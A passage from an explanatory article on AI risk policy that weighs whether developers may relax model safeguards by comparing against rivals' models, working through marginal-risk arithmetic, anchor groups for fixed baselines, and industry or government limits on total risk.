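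Such a comparison is riskier still when the new model is open-weight. A company that operates a closed model can withdraw it or add safeguards within hours, which limits what attackers can do. But if another developer has already used the closed model's availability to justify releasing an equally capable open-weight model, copies of that model will remain. For this reason, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, say that comparisons with other models are useful but should not be the only test. They warn of a "slippery slope" in which developers justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last.

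European transport regulation shows that a moving baseline can also make safety standards stricter. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the regulation requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If engineers make trains safer, the standard for the next train rises. But a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new language model usually adds to what attackers can use. An AI company that compares its safeguards with a careless rival's also uses the worst existing practice as its standard, instead of the best.

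### Does matching a rival's model add no risk?

The argument for lowering safeguards assumes that attackers who want help already get it from the rival's unprotected model. According to GovAI, when the models are equally capable, this is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

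An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Each of 100 would-be attackers has a 1% chance of success without a model and a 10% chance with either company's model. The rival's model has no safeguards. The developer's model is famous, and its safeguards currently work perfectly.

| Who uses the rival's model | Expected successes now | If the developer removes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
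| All 100 attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Only 60 attackers | 6.4 | 10 |
| Only 60, and using both models raises their chance to 13% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

If everyone already uses the rival's model, removing the safeguards changes nothing. If only 60 do, the other 40 gain a tool they didn't have, and the expected number of successes rises by 56%. If the models also complement each other, it rises by 84%. Ignoring complementary models, the increase is

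N(1 − a)(p − q)

where N is the number of attackers, a is the share who already use the rival's model, p is the chance of success with a model and q is the chance without one. The increase is zero only if a is 1 or the models don't help.

The developer's case is strongest when the rival's model is famous, free and easy to run. If 98 of the 100 attackers already used it, removing the safeguards would add only 0.18 expected successes. The example may also exaggerate the danger in the second row, because people who haven't found the rival's model are probably less capable attackers. But a person who can't install an open-weight model may have no trouble using a well-known chatbot.

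The developer also has to get the facts right. GovAI divides the assessment into three steps: judging how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether weakening the developer's own safeguards would raise the total risk. If a company had an 80% chance of being right at each step and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. GovAI notes that companies already struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet established whether the model definitely needed them. Commercial pressure also makes companies more likely to err in the direction that suits them.

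### The objection to marginal risk itself

Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for safety decisions. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless, and these critics see no reason to treat AI companies differently. GovAI similarly finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax the rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

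GovAI also gives the legal analogy of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its failure to protect him made no difference, since he would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every company liable.

There is a partial counterexample in biology. GovAI acknowledges that if several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict supervision, so regulators are comparing the new laboratory with other regulated ones rather than with the most careless one.

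The dispute is partly about how much one company contributes to the total risk. Critics argue that each leading developer should account for a substantial part of it because there are only a handful of them. This is roughly true if the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 points, or about a third. Defenders of marginal risk reply that a catastrophe may be likely whatever one company does. If each developer has an 80% chance of causing one, the total is 99.2%, and the third adds only 3.2 points. If the same flaw would affect either every developer or none, the third adds nothing.

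That reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it is an odd defence of the third developer. A 96% chance of catastrophe without that company is a reason for everyone to stop, and it doesn't make 99.2% acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the extra risks the other developers may take to stay ahead of another competitor.

The more basic problem is that a company can estimate its own effect correctly and still follow a bad rule. Suppose that two companies sell equally capable models, and that the expected number of attacks is 10 if neither has safeguards, nine if one does and one if both do. While the other company has no safeguards, each correctly estimates that adding its own would prevent only one attack, and may decide they aren't worth adding. An agreement to add safeguards at both companies would prevent nine attacks, but assessing each company's decision separately misses most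 of that benefit.

Defenders also say that safety-minded companies usually justify building AI by their belief that taking part improves the chances of a good outcome, rather than by their small marginal risk. That belief could be a reason to build a model, but it is hard to see how it could justify releasing one with weaker safeguards.

### Reporting both numbers

A developer can measure its model against both baselines instead of choosing one. One trial can measure both gains if one group has web search, a second has existing models and a third has the new model. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use and be more open about what contributes to the risk.

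Reporting both numbers doesn't determine what to do when they disagree. A developer could decide in advance on rules like these:

| | Small gain over current models | Large gain over current models |
|---|---|---|
| Below the fixed limit | Ordinary release | More testing before release |
| Above the fixed limit | Strong safeguards, even if rivals have none | Strong safeguards or no release |

People on both sides could probably accept three of the four cells. They disagree about a model that exceeds the fixed limit but adds little to what is already available. Supporters of a moving baseline would allow weaker safeguards for that model because strict ones would achieve little. A developer that hasn't committed to a baseline before seeing the results can quote whichever number supports the release.

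A small gain over current models can still be a useful warning. Raman and colleagues advise developers to respond to small gains by testing more widely or in more depth. They advise against treating every detectable gain as intolerable, since this would punish developers for running sensitive tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. These tests could catch a new danger that barely affects the average score.

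### Keeping an anchor group

A developer that relies on an old score can check it with an anchor group, a small group that takes the test under the original conditions in each new trial.

Suppose people without language models scored 20 in 2026, and people with a new model score 50 in 2029, a difference of 30 points. If an anchor group in 2029 scores 26 under the 2026 conditions, something other than the new model has raised scores by six points, perhaps better training or leaked questions. The developer should report a gain of 24. This correction would be rough, because with 50 people in the anchor group and the same spread of scores as before, the group's average would be uncertain by about four points either way.

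A comparison group without language models would become harder to recruit and supervise each year. An alternative is to let the group use a stored copy of an open-weight model from a stated date, which would also keep the baseline fixed. Researchers would need to measure once, at the start, how much that model added over web search. Otherwise, the result would leave out gains from AI before that date.

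If a developer does update its baseline, it should carry the earlier gains forward. Suppose it moves the baseline after the second release in the table of five, when the total gain is 12 points, and the third release adds six more. A running total would show a gain of 18 points, the same as with the original baseline, while a total reset to zero would show only six.

### A limit on total risk

Some industries set limits on total risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a similar limit for AI, small increases in risk would count towards the total.

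It would also show how much a given increase matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally favors limits on the increase in risk caused by AI, but argues for stating them in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also says it is unclear whether the baseline for such a limit should include current AI systems.

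Applying a limit requires an estimate of the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then calculates how much the models add. The first estimate is a pre-AI baseline, expressed as a risk instead of a test score.

History gives only a loose estimate of the probability of very rare events. If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in 50 years, the data are still compatible with an annual probability of almost 6%. Nobody could use that record to show that the risk was below a limit of 0.1%. Nuclear engineers have an easier task, because they can often work from the known failure rates of components.

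A developer can instead limit a model's abilities and leave a wide margin for error. For open-weight models, Raman and colleagues suggest staying well below expert level, for example at half of it. Half the average expert's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is about 11%, far below the leading models' scores. If developers applied this rule to that test, they could not release any of those models with open weights without first removing much of the model's knowledge of virology.

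### Who would hold the limit

Someone has to divide a limit on total risk among companies. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of a major attack each year. Without AI the chance is 0.04%, existing models add 0.03 percentage points, and each new model would add another 0.01, so there is room for three more. If four companies each have a model ready, a first-come, first-served rule would reward whichever company tested least and released soonest.

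No company can do this job alone, because each controls only its own models and knows little about its rivals' safeguards. An industry association would know more. The Frontier Model Forum has called for shared practice on baselines, and suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. But that standard would be a moving baseline, and the promise wouldn't bind companies outside the Forum. When the Forum made the suggestion in 2025, its members were six American companies and included none of the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

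Governments can enforce a limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps it. In a scenario borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, so they are not evidence that the system would work.

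A cap on each company's risk also lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. If each company may create an independent 1% risk, the total is almost 3% with three companies and 9.6% with ten. To hold the total steady, the government would have to tighten the cap whenever another company reached the frontier.

A single government can't control models that people download from abroad. Ziosi and colleagues treat the build-up of risk across the industry as an open problem, and name developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations as the groups best placed to work on it. None of these has the legal powers of a national regulator. The British and American government institutes that already test models from several companies and countries could keep a running total of the risk, but somebody else would have to act on it.

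Whoever was responsible for the limit would also need a plan for when the total exceeded it. Chen and Alaga want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Companies can restore the safeguards on their closed models, but they can't recall open-weight ones. The only remedy for those is better defence. Developing a vaccine or securing old computer systems can take years, so the work would have to begin well before the total reached the limit.
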